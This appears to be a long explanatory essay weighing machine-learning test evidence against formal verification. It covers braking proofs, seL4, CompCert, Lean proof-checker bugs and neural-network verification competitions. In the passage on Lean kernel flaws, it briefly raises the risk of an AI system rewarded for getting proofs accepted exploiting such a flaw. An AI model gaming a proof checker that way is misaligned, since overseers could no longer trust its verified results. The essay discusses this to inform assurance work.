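# Evidence from Machine Learning and Evidence from Formal Models: How Far Each Supports Trust in a System

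## Explicit models, learned models and the evidence each can give

Deciding whether to rely on a machine requires evidence about how it will behave, which engineers get in two main ways. They can reason from a description of the machine, as a bridge designer calculates loads before construction, or they can observe it in tests or in service and count how often it goes wrong. Most engineering combines the two. But a machine learning system gets its behaviour from data instead of a designer's description, so engineers have far less to calculate from, and most of what anyone knows about the system comes from observing it.

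Engineers and machine-learning researchers use the word "model" for nearly opposite things. An *explicit model* is a written description (equations, rules, a program with a defined meaning) from which a person can derive how a system will behave. A *learned model* is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters a training procedure has fitted to data. When engineers call a method "model-based", they mean that it uses an explicit model, so a "model-based" car and a car "running a model" can represent competing approaches.

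In *A Very Brief Introduction to Machine Learning With Applications to Communication Systems*, Simeone (2018) compares the two routes using the example of a decoder for a wireless link, the component that works out which message a distorted radio signal carried. On the conventional route, an engineer studies the physics of the channel between transmitter and receiver, models it mathematically, and derives a decoder that is optimal for that model. On the learning route, the engineer can build a decoder without needing the physics, by collecting many received signals together with the messages that produced them, choosing a family of candidate functions, and using an algorithm to select the one that best matches the examples.

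Simeone gives two reasons for using a learned model. Sometimes engineers know the physics, but the decoder it calls for is too slow to run (an "algorithm deficit"). They can still simulate the channel and measure how well the learned decoder performs. In the harder case, a "model deficit", nobody knows enough to write a mathematical model. Any performance bound then depends on the assumptions that the family of functions contains a good one and that the examples represent what the system will encounter in use.

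### Evidence from calculation and evidence from observation

*Model-based evidence* is what engineers conclude by calculation or proof from an explicit model. Its strictest form is the *formal guarantee*, a mathematically proved statement about behaviour that is true whenever its stated assumptions hold. To obtain one, the engineer first writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *Formal verification* is the process of proving mathematically that the system meets its specification.

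*Empirical evidence* is what people conclude from observing a system in tests or in use, and it too depends on conditions. Anyone who reports a failure count has to state the *operating conditions*, the circumstances that the system is meant for and that the claim covers. A statistical test also has to reproduce the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. A thousand hours on an empty motorway are little evidence of how a car will behave outside a school as children leave. Another concern is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used in training or testing and the data the system receives later. A pedestrian detector tested on Californian streets in summer and then sold in Norway will encounter it when winter comes.

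Safety standards rank these kinds of evidence. Joseph Sifakis of the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble used the standards' vocabulary in his 2019 Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture, *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?* Sifakis is one of the founders of the model-based tradition and shared the 2007 Turing Award for helping to develop automatic verification. In his terms, passing tests gives "sufficient" evidence. *Conclusive evidence*, which only model-based techniques supply, settles a claim for every case the explicit model covers.

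Sifakis defined "conclusive" evidence more strongly than that, as evidence that no further experiment can falsify. This definition is too strong, because experiments near the speed of light falsify Newton's mechanics, which is just the type of scientific knowledge he had in mind. A proof is conclusive within the model, but as Simeone notes, engineers can rely on such guarantees only as far as they trust the model to represent reality.

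A specification can also fail to capture what its designers intended. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to a software engineering conference, Mary Shaw (2026) retold a case that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took "controlled variables" to mean the values their software set, such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. Even a flawless formal proof that the program left its own variables unchanged would not have prevented the overheating.

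### Two kinds of knowledge

Sifakis bases his ranking of evidence on a ranking of knowledge. He puts plain facts, such as today's temperature, at the bottom. Empirical generalisations come next, then scientific and technical knowledge, which explicit models justify, and then mathematics. He places the output of neural networks among the empirical generalisations and objects to people who treat it as equal in quality to science.

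Sifakis explained the difference with two experiments that both start from observations. In the first, he plays Galileo, applying forces to a body, observing its accelerations and generalising that acceleration is proportional to force. Other people can write this law down, calculate with it and check it against new cases. In the second, he looks at many pictures and sorts the cats from the dogs. A network trained on the pictures can sort them too, but training it produces no such law, because nobody can state formally what separates a cat from a dog. Sifakis concluded that machine learning gives predictability without explainability.

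*Testing System Intelligence* (2023) calls data-based techniques "unbeatable" at generating knowledge from high-dimensional data, such as images, where each example holds thousands or millions of numbers. But the paper argues that without an explicit and faithful model of how a network behaves, formal verification cannot start, and validation gives weaker guarantees than it would with one.

Sifakis (2026) notes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that testing can expose defects in any software but cannot prove that none remain. With conventional software, engineers can add a proof, or at least measure coverage by checking whether their tests have exercised every line or logical branch. Sifakis sees no equivalent measure for a neural network, so a tester who finds no defects cannot say how much of the system the tests have reached.

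### Why neither approach is enough for a self-driving car

Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that engineers should not rely on explicit models alone, even where lives are at stake. They contend that the problem is too complex for traditional model-based techniques, and that end-to-end machine learning does not provide the trustworthiness autonomous systems need.

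The first half of the diagnosis is about open environments. Critical-systems engineering assumes that designers know the requirements from the start and can break them down into properties of components. Risk analysis assumes that they can list the hazards and build a defence against each. For a car in traffic, the list becomes too long to manage; one analysis that Sifakis and Harel cite has 176 types of hazard. Some hazards arise only from the way vehicles interact. If four cars arrive at a four-way stop and each strictly obeys the right-of-way rule, all four wait for one another indefinitely. A proof about any one of those cars would not reveal the problem. Sifakis and Harel judge formal verification of the global properties of such systems infeasible.

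The second half concerns cars in which one large network takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration commands. Sifakis and Harel know of no rigorous way to validate such a design, though they point to promising results on extracting mathematical descriptions from certain simple kinds of network. A trained network is, after all, a mathematical function, and its owner has every parameter. But even a complete description of the function would leave the other gap, because proving that a network recognises pedestrians also requires a specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

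Sifakis and Harel argue from engineering experience and report no experiment comparing the two approaches. They propose a hybrid design in which learned perception supplies the input to decisions made with explicit models. But they concede that simulation and testing are the only feasible means of validating a whole autonomous system, however its developers built it.

### A car that must brake

A small piece of the driving problem shows where the line between the two approaches falls. A car is travelling towards a stopped obstacle, say a person standing in the road, and it must halt in time. If its speed is *v*, the delay before the brakes bite is *t*, and the brakes then slow it at a steady rate *a*, the distance it needs is

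*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while they do, so it must start responding at least 35 metres away. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the distance rises to 60 metres. A braking rule of this sort lends itself to proof, and engineers can measure or bound every quantity in the formula. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture, Sifakis showed a similar calculation from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye, for the safe distance between two moving cars, and remarked that the mathematics was at high-school level.

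The rule is useless unless the car detects that somebody is there, and there is no formula for detecting a person. A person may be tall or crouching, pushing a bicycle, wearing a rain cape, or visible only as a shoulder behind a parked van. Any definition short enough to write would exclude some people and include some objects, such as lamp posts. This is a pure case of Simeone's model deficit, so developers collect labelled images and train a network. Such networks make mistakes that no driver would. Sifakis and Harel cite a report of an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

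Simeone warns that, with a model deficit, learning suits tasks that tolerate some error and need no provable guarantee. Recognising a person in the road fits that description poorly. If the network first detects the person at 15 metres, then on the dry-road figures above the car travels 10 metres before its brakes act and hits the person at about 64 km/h, even though the braking rule works as designed.

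### How rare failures have to be

The tolerable amount of error depends on the task. Sifakis and Harel call a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unpredictable events. *Trustworthiness*, in that sense, is the degree to which people can rely on a system to do what they require under such conditions. Engineers express it in probabilities, such as the chance of a failure in an hour of operation. The *criticality* of a task is how severe the consequences of a failure are, and so how rare failures must be. It is the same whatever system performs the task. Controlling a nuclear plant is highly critical whether a person or a program does it, while most web services are "best effort" and offer no guarantees. Sifakis's rule is to trust a system with a task when its trustworthiness matches the task's criticality.

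The table lists failure rates for four grades of assurance. The last column shows what each rate means for one machine running continuously.

| Grade | Failures per hour | On average, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10⁻³ | six weeks |
| Modest | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| Strong | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years |
| Exceptional | 10⁻¹² | 114 million years |

Civil aviation works at the third grade. Sifakis called its figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour "the magic number" and told his audience not to ask him how anyone computes it. The figure comes from European certification guidance for large aeroplanes, which starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes roughly a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems. All such failures together are therefore allowed to cause one serious accident per ten million flight hours. The guidance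 then assumes, as a round figure, a hundred failure conditions that could each destroy an aircraft, and allows each a hundredth of that rate, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

So small a number matters because a fleet flies so many hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, accumulate 90 million hours. Over that time, a catastrophic failure condition at the modest grade would cause about ninety crashes. At the strong grade, the odds are better than ten to one that it would never happen.

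Developers can't read a rate like that off an instrument, so they have to argue for it in an *assurance case* (or safety case), a structured argument that links the evidence to a claim that the system is acceptably safe. Sifakis and Harel doubt that confidence in autonomous systems will reach the level of confidence in aircraft, and they recommend leaving some of the work to people. In 2026 Sifakis set the requirement for safety-critical tasks at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and called it impossible to achieve with current AI components, though he gave no measured failure rate for any of them.

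### Can a record of success carry the claim?

Shaw shares some of Sifakis's doubt. She argues that the statistical foundation of large language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. She relies on the safety researcher Philip Koopman. Engineers usually refine requirements step by step and check each step rigorously, and Koopman argues that machine learning breaks this process because its results are only probable.

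Shaw regards full formal correctness as usually impractical. She recommends "sufficient correctness", with a threshold that rises as failures become more serious and as fewer people are watching who might catch them. A difficulty for both her and Sifakis is that 10⁻⁹ per hour is itself a probability, and engineers have always accepted chance in worn parts and noisy inputs. Shaw replies that the statistical basis of a language model differs in kind from the randomness of physical components. She may be right, but her argument is unfinished, because she presents the difference as a challenge that her field has yet to work out.

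Others think that trust rests on a long enough record of success anyway. Sifakis, who opposes this view, attributes it to the makers of self-driving cars. The Computing Community Consortium (2019), an American computing research body, reported his paraphrase: "I've driven a hundred million miles without accident. Okay that means it's safe." There is a better case for the view than this. Scientists came to trust Newton's laws because predictions from them kept coming true, and passengers board aircraft without having read a proof that they are safe. A record from the road also includes failures whose causes no designer thought to model, and the reactor story shows how much such failures can matter.

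Philosophy partly supports this view. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), epistemologists broadly take trustworthiness to be the capacity to serve as a reliable source of knowledge, which it seems a track record could show. But the paper sets a higher standard for AI systems, which includes competence, falsifiability and virtuous conduct, such as honesty. Sifakis goes further and argues that good behaviour would not be enough even if testers could establish it.

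Much of the practical disagreement is about how many failure-free hours it takes to support a given failure rate, and whether the system that produced the record is still the one in use. Sifakis says that once regulators have certified an aircraft, its maker may not change any software or hardware component, and that manufacturers buy the parts for fifty years of production in advance. Carmakers, by contrast, may send out new software every month. A hundred million miles on last month's version are evidence about this month's only if somebody can say what the update left unchanged, and when the update is a retrained network, every parameter may have changed.

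## What a formal proof shows about a designed system

A proof, like a driving record, applies to only one version of a car, but engineers can obtain it before the car has moved, and it can cover speeds and distances that no test driver will ever try. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2025) writes the task of formal verification as *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, which means that the program or explicit model *M* has property *P* in environment *E*. People have to write down all three before they can prove anything. *P* is the specification, and *E* describes whatever surrounds the system, such as the road.

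### A proof that a car will stop

The braking rule is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose a car's brakes engage half a second after the command and then decelerate it at 5 metres per second squared, more gently than in the earlier example. From 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The rule is to command full braking while the gap to the obstacle is still at least 50 metres, and the specification is that the gap never falls below zero.

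In the explicit model, the obstacle stands still. The car travels at 20 metres per second or less, keeps its speed during the delay, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second until it stops.

So far the arithmetic covers one speed. To cover all of them, verifiers look for an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves. If no step can make it false, it stays true however long the system runs. A suitable invariant here is that the gap is always at least as long as the distance the car still needs:

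gap ≥ *vr* + *v*² / 10

where *v* is the car's current speed and *r* is the part of the delay still to run. (The 10 is twice the deceleration.) The proof has four steps.

1. When the order goes out, *r* is 0.5 seconds. The right-hand side is then 0.5*v* + *v*²/10, which grows with speed and reaches 50 at 20 metres per second. The gap is at least 50 metres, so the invariant holds at every permitted speed.
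2. During the delay, the gap shrinks at the rate *v*. The term *vr* shrinks at the same rate, because *r* is counting down, so the invariant survives.
3. During braking, *r* is zero and *v*²/10 shrinks at the rate 2*v* × 5/10, which is *v*. The gap is shrinking at the rate *v* as well, so the invariant survives again.
4. The right-hand side can never be negative. Since the gap is at least as large, the gap can't be negative either.

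The proof covers every speed between zero and 20 metres per second, which no tester could do because there are infinitely many. But it guarantees only what the specification literally states. From 20 metres per second, the car may stop with its bumper touching the obstacle and still satisfy the specification, so a designer who wants a metre of clearance has to include that in the specification.

On ice, the brakes might manage only 2 metres per second squared. The car then needs 10 + 100 = 110 metres to stop, and step 3 fails, because *v*²/10 shrinks at only 0.4*v* while the gap shrinks at *v*. If the car is doing 20 metres per second and brakes at 50 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply, because the explicit model assumes stronger braking than the ice allows. Engineers could prove a new rule with a threshold of 110 metres, but the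 car would then brake much earlier than necessary on dry roads. Or they could have the car estimate the grip and choose its own threshold, but safety would then depend on the estimate.

### Searching every state or reasoning about them

Computers can do much of this work in two ways. In *model checking*, the technique Sifakis helped to develop, a program visits every state that the explicit model can reach and tests the property in each one. Suppose an engineer rounds the car's speed to whole metres per second, the gap to whole metres up to 200, and the remaining delay to tenths of a second. That makes 21 × 201 × 6 = 25,326 combinations, which a computer can search almost instantly. If the program finds a collision, it prints the steps that lead there, which a designer may find more useful than a proof.

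The weakness of model checking is that the number of states grows exponentially as parts are added to a system. Two such cars have 25,326² combinations of states, about 641 million, and ten have more than 10⁴³. Researchers have found compact ways to represent huge sets of states, but some systems are still too large to search completely. The result also holds only for the rounded model of the car, so someone has to argue that the rounding does not matter for the real one.

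Like the four steps above, *theorem proving* works with formulas instead of individual states, so it can handle infinitely many states. However, a person usually has to find the invariant. With an interactive theorem prover, a person supplies the steps of the argument and the program checks each one against the rules of logic. For systems that mix continuous motion with on-off decisions, like a braking car, Wing points to specialised formalisms such as differential dynamic logic, which lets engineers reason about equations of motion and program steps together.

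### From the proved design to the running program

A proof about a braking rule does not yet cover the program in the car. Suppose the designer's proof requires braking to start by 50 metres, and the program checks the gap ten times a second. At 20 metres per second the car travels 2 metres between checks, so it may be 50.5 metres away at one check and 48.5 metres away at the next, when it brakes too late. The programmer has to set the threshold at 52 metres to ensure that braking starts in time.

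Programmers get such things wrong even when they start from a good formal design. Antithesis describes an example in *finding bugs in raft implementations*. Raft, a procedure by which a group of servers agrees on the order of events, has a formal specification, but the people who turn it into working code add assumptions of their own. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in making this point, but the braking program is an example of the same problem.

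Verifiers close this gap by proving *refinement*, meaning that the abstract version allows everything the detailed version can do. A large class of properties proved for the abstract version then also holds for the detailed one. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. An error in a kernel can undermine every program that runs on it.

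Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they connected three versions of the kernel by proof. The scheduler, which picks the task to run next, illustrates how the versions differ. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may choose any task that is ready, or none. The executable specification adds priorities and queues. The third version is the C code that runs on the machine, about 8,700 lines with pointers and arrays. The team used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable specification.

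The team spent most of its work on the upper refinement step proving invariants, more than 150 in all. One kind requires that, in a list whose entries point both forwards and backwards, each backward link leads to the entry before it. The kernel briefly breaks this invariant whenever it inserts an entry, so the team had to prove that the kernel always repairs the list in time.

Klein and colleagues could then conclude that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, whatever the programs running on it do, including malicious ones. Before they began the proof about the C code, student projects and work on porting the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof work uncovered another 144. Most were slips, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The first 16 came from ordinary use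 rather than a determined search, so the counts are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, but they do show what a thorough proof can find in code that people are already running.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

These conclusions all depend on assumptions. In 2009 Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that about 600 lines of hand-written assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The project has since shortened the list. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users no longer need to trust the compiler on some types of processor, because an automatic tool verifies its output. They still have to make sure that no device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory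 directly.

One assumption on the list is false, as the project acknowledges. The proof that secrets do not leak from one program to another assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The model leaves out timing, so the proof does not rule out a spy program that learns something by measuring how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid, but only for the channels in the model.

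### Where the errors in verified software lay

Formally verified software still sometimes fails, and the location of each failure is informative. CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a C program. In 2011, a team at the University of Utah tested it along with ten other compilers. The team used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, then ran each program through several compilers and looked for disagreements. They found errors in every compiler, including CompCert.

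Six of CompCert's errors were wrong translations in the front end, which reads the program first and was unverified at the time. Two more came from the explicit model of one processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. In the stage that optimises the program, the team found errors in all the other compilers but none in CompCert. They used about six years of processor time trying to make its newest version produce wrong code, and failed. The 2019 post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* quotes this result with approval on the blog of Richard Lipton, who had co-written a famous attack on program verification forty years earlier.

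*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs across IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each system spreads data or computation over several servers. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it under faults such as lost or duplicated messages.

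| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's developers expected one read from the network to return a whole request; when it returned part of one, the server crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's left out the requirement to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions, IronFleet's tools passed incorrect programs |
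| The protocols that keep the servers consistent | 0 | None found |

The most impressive result in the table is that Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes. These protocols are notoriously hard to program, and the search lasted more than eight months. The researchers also reviewed the known bugs of mature systems without proofs and found many in the protocols. Still, three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in the operating system or elsewhere.

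Two of the cases are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated IronFleet's missing requirement by changing seven lines so that the server no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the requirement part of the property they had set out to prove. One of the eleven bugs in the first row, which crashed Verdi, was in code generated from a verified program. The code ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, which the proof did not rule out because it did not account for memory use.

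Reports from 2026 fit the pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April, is about a file-compression program called lean-zip. AI agents wrote and verified it in Lean, which is both a theorem prover and a programming language. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. A program that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so a specification needs more than one. The blogger had an AI agent attack lean-zip with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a serious one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. It also found a way to crash lean-zip through the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved anything.

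Verified software is now in commercial use. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes SampCert, which generates the random noise that an Amazon service adds to protect people's data. More than 12,000 lines of proof support it. The deployed code does not pass through Lean's compiler, so Amazon has to trust the tool that extracts the code but not the compiler.

Buyers can't always tell how much a proof covers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports security vulnerabilities in libcrux, an encryption library that its makers advertised as formally verified and offering the highest level of assurance. In March, Symbolic Software reported another flaw, in one of the library's decryption routines, that an attacker could use to take down a service. The term "formally verified" means little to a buyer unless the seller states which properties the proof covers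 and for which parts of the code.

### Who checks the proof?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, found its mistakes, simplified it and used the theorem elsewhere. They objected that proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody will do this for them. They added that real specifications are as messy as the programs they describe, and that programmers change their programs all the time, so they would never finish proving them correct.

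The usual reply to the complaint about readers is that computers now check proofs instead. If a program has checked every step in the 200,000 lines of proof about seL4, people need only read the specification and trust the checker. Klein and colleagues point out that Isabelle can export a proof for a second, much smaller program to check independently.

In July 2026, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers (Brossard, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, 2026). Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid, accepted it, as did an independently written checker. The kernel had a flaw that let a person "prove" anything, including 0 = 1. Lean's developers had a fix available four days after the disproof appeared. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026)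 described another bug, which affected every stable release up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits, a security company, had used it to make Lean display a bogus proof as checked.

An honest engineer would be unlikely to run into the July flaw by accident, because exploiting it took deliberately crafted code. The flaw matters much more when a proof comes from a stranger, or from an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted. The way people caught it also partly supports De Millo and his colleagues. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts sceptical experts, and one of them traced the flaw within three days. A false proof about a compression library might have gone unread for years.

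The work needed to repair seL4's proof after a change to the kernel varies widely. When the team added a simple system call, the repair took less than a week. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and that repair took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort. So verifiers don't have to start again after each update, but a carmaker that releases new software every month would have to plan its changes around the proof.

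### Can anyone prove something about a machine?

Fetzer (1988) raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and logic alone cannot establish what a physical process will do. Fetzer concluded that verifying a program, in the sense of guaranteeing how a machine will behave when it runs, is impossible in principle.

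The article angered many computer scientists, who protested that nobody competent had ever claimed otherwise. Klein and colleagues concede that verification "can never be absolute". The seL4 project warns its users that a cosmic ray can change the memory so that the proof no longer applies to the machine. Fetzer was right about what proofs cannot do, as the ice example shows. But his argument applies to every calculation in engineering, and people still calculate the loads on a bridge. A proof leaves engineers less to check, because they can examine a short list of assumptions about the hardware and surroundings instead of asking whether thousands of lines of code are right in every circumstance.

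Verifiers do have to examine the designed system, preferably on real equipment. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic arm designed to grab debris in orbit. Its verifiers wrote 20 formal requirements, proved some properties in advance and monitored others as the arm ran. Some requirements had seemed to be met in simulation, but experiments on a physical test rig exposed hardware limitations that the simulation had not shown.

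Even a perfect model of the hardware would leave the specification open to doubt. Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accept this, but answer that their abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes are easier to spot in it.

That helps only if the reader understands the words as the author did. In Leveson's chemical reactor, the programmers would have approved "leave all controlled variables as they were" without hesitation, because to them it plainly meant the valve settings. Shaw explains the accident by distinguishing the world, where people have needs, from the machine that is supposed to serve them. A proof that code meets its specification covers only the machine. Checking that the specification expresses what people need takes someone who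 understands both the world and the machine.

The verifiers might have discovered the misreading if they had put the chemistry into their explicit model and tried to prove that the temperature stays below a limit. The proof would have failed, because a catalyst valve that stays open violates that limit. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) identifies this as a general weakness and argues that many of the worst accidents happen when every component meets its requirements but the components interact in ways nobody foresaw, often because engineers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. But drawing a wider boundary means adding more of the world to the explicit model, and each addition could be wrong.

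### What makes evidence conclusive

The braking proof is conclusive for every speed, moment and distance in the model. To rely on it for a real car, people also need empirical evidence that the car and the road match the model, from brake tests on different surfaces, measurements of the delay, and trials of the sensor that reports the gap.

If the proof is sound, a collision can happen only when at least one assumption is false, so the chance of a collision is no greater than the sum of the chances that each assumption fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that the road gives too little grip in one emergency stop in 10,000, the brakes respond late in one in a million, and the sensor misses the obstacle or misjudges its distance in one in 1,000. The sum is about 1.1 in 1,000, and the proof cannot guarantee a lower risk than that, however carefully mathematicians have checked it. Nearly all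 of the remaining risk comes from the sensor, and in a self-driving car the software that interprets its signals is usually a trained neural network.

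## Formal proofs about trained neural networks

Engineers can also prove things about a trained network, because they have all its parameters. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Most then apply a *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Finding something worth proving is harder. Since nobody can define a person in terms of pixels, researchers who work on image networks mostly prove that small changes to the input do not change the answer, which requires no such definition.

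They call this property *local robustness*. Let *x* be an image that the network labels "person", and let *ε* be the most that any pixel value may change. The network is robust at *x* if

label(*x′*) = label(*x*) for every image *x′* whose pixel values all lie within *ε* of those in *x*

Pixel brightness usually comes in whole steps from 0 to 255, so *ε* = 2/255 allows two steps up or down, which most people would not notice. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can take five values, a single proof covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ versions of the image.

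### Solving the network exactly

A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. If each neuron's behavior were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard methods could quickly determine whether any permitted input breaks the property. But 300 neurons with two possibilities each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that avoids examining most of these combinations. It first solves the linear equations, temporarily letting neurons violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs them one at a time, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only if the repairs keep failing. It returns either an input that violates the property or a proof that no such input exists.

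Katz and colleagues tried formal proof on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that warns pilots of collisions. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers describing the relative position and motion of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a sharp left turn. Engineers can write specifications for these networks that are meaningful to a pilot. For example, one requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

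Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In this annual competition, research groups run their verification programs on the same problems. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 claims about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per claim. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

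Katz and colleagues proved that solving the problem exactly is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### Bounding the output

Other programs calculate limits on the output without working through the cases. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show how:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

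*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₂ − *h*₁

Suppose *x*₁ may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. An engineer wants to prove that *y* is always greater than 0.1. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, works through the network one layer at a time, using the ranges of each layer's inputs to bound its outputs.

1. The smallest possible value of *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and *h*₁ lies in [0.1, 0.5].
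2. In the same way, *h*₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9].
3. The smallest *h*₂ minus the largest *h*₁ is 0, and the largest *h*₂ minus the smallest *h*₁ is 0.8. So *y* lies in [0, 0.8].

This fails to confirm the claim, although the claim is true. For these inputs, both ReLUs leave their values unchanged, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies in [0.2, 0.6]. The method lost precision in the third step, where it combined *h*₂ = 0.5, which requires *x*₁ = 0.4, with *h*₁ = 0.5, which requires *x*₁ = 0.6.

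Even so, the calculated range always contains the true one, so the method never confirms a false claim. For example, the range [0, 0.8] would not confirm the false claim that *y* is always greater than 0.3. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard terms. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete.

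Programs recover the lost precision in two ways. One is to split the problem into pieces. If the program slices the range of *x*₁ into strips of width *w*, the same arithmetic shows that *y* is at least 0.2 − *w* in each strip. Two strips give a lower limit of 0.1, which just falls short, and four give 0.15, which proves the claim. An image has thousands of inputs, too many to slice, so programs for image networks usually split on neurons instead, treating the two cases of a ReLU separately.

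The other way is to carry formulas forward as well as numbers. A program that stores *h*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *h*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ can cancel *x*₁ and get the exact answer. If a ReLU's input could have either sign, no single linear formula fits, so the program encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If the input lies between −1 and 1, the upper line rises from 0 to 1, so at an input of 0 it allows an output of 0.5, though the true output is 0. Programs such as α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, adjust these lines to tighten the limits. When the limits are still too loose, they treat a neuron's positive and negative inputs as separate cases.

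A check that needs less computation uses the network's *Lipschitz constant*, a single number that limits how much the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. In the small network, each layer stretches distances by a factor of at most √2 and a ReLU never stretches them, so *y* changes by at most 2 per unit. At the centre of the permitted region *y* is 0.4, and no permitted point is more than 0.142 away. So *y* can't fall below 0.4 − 0.284 = 0.116, which also proves the claim. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that such checks take milliseconds per input and that other researchers have applied them to networks with billions of parameters. However, because one constant has to cover every input, the check often rejects images at which the network is robust.

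### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 24 sets, containing 3,373 claims. The program α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the claims, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

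The largest network in the main track was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, though some of these claims allow only one pixel to change. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. Another problem set uses small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They label only about 60 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN still proved only 123 of 200 claims about them.

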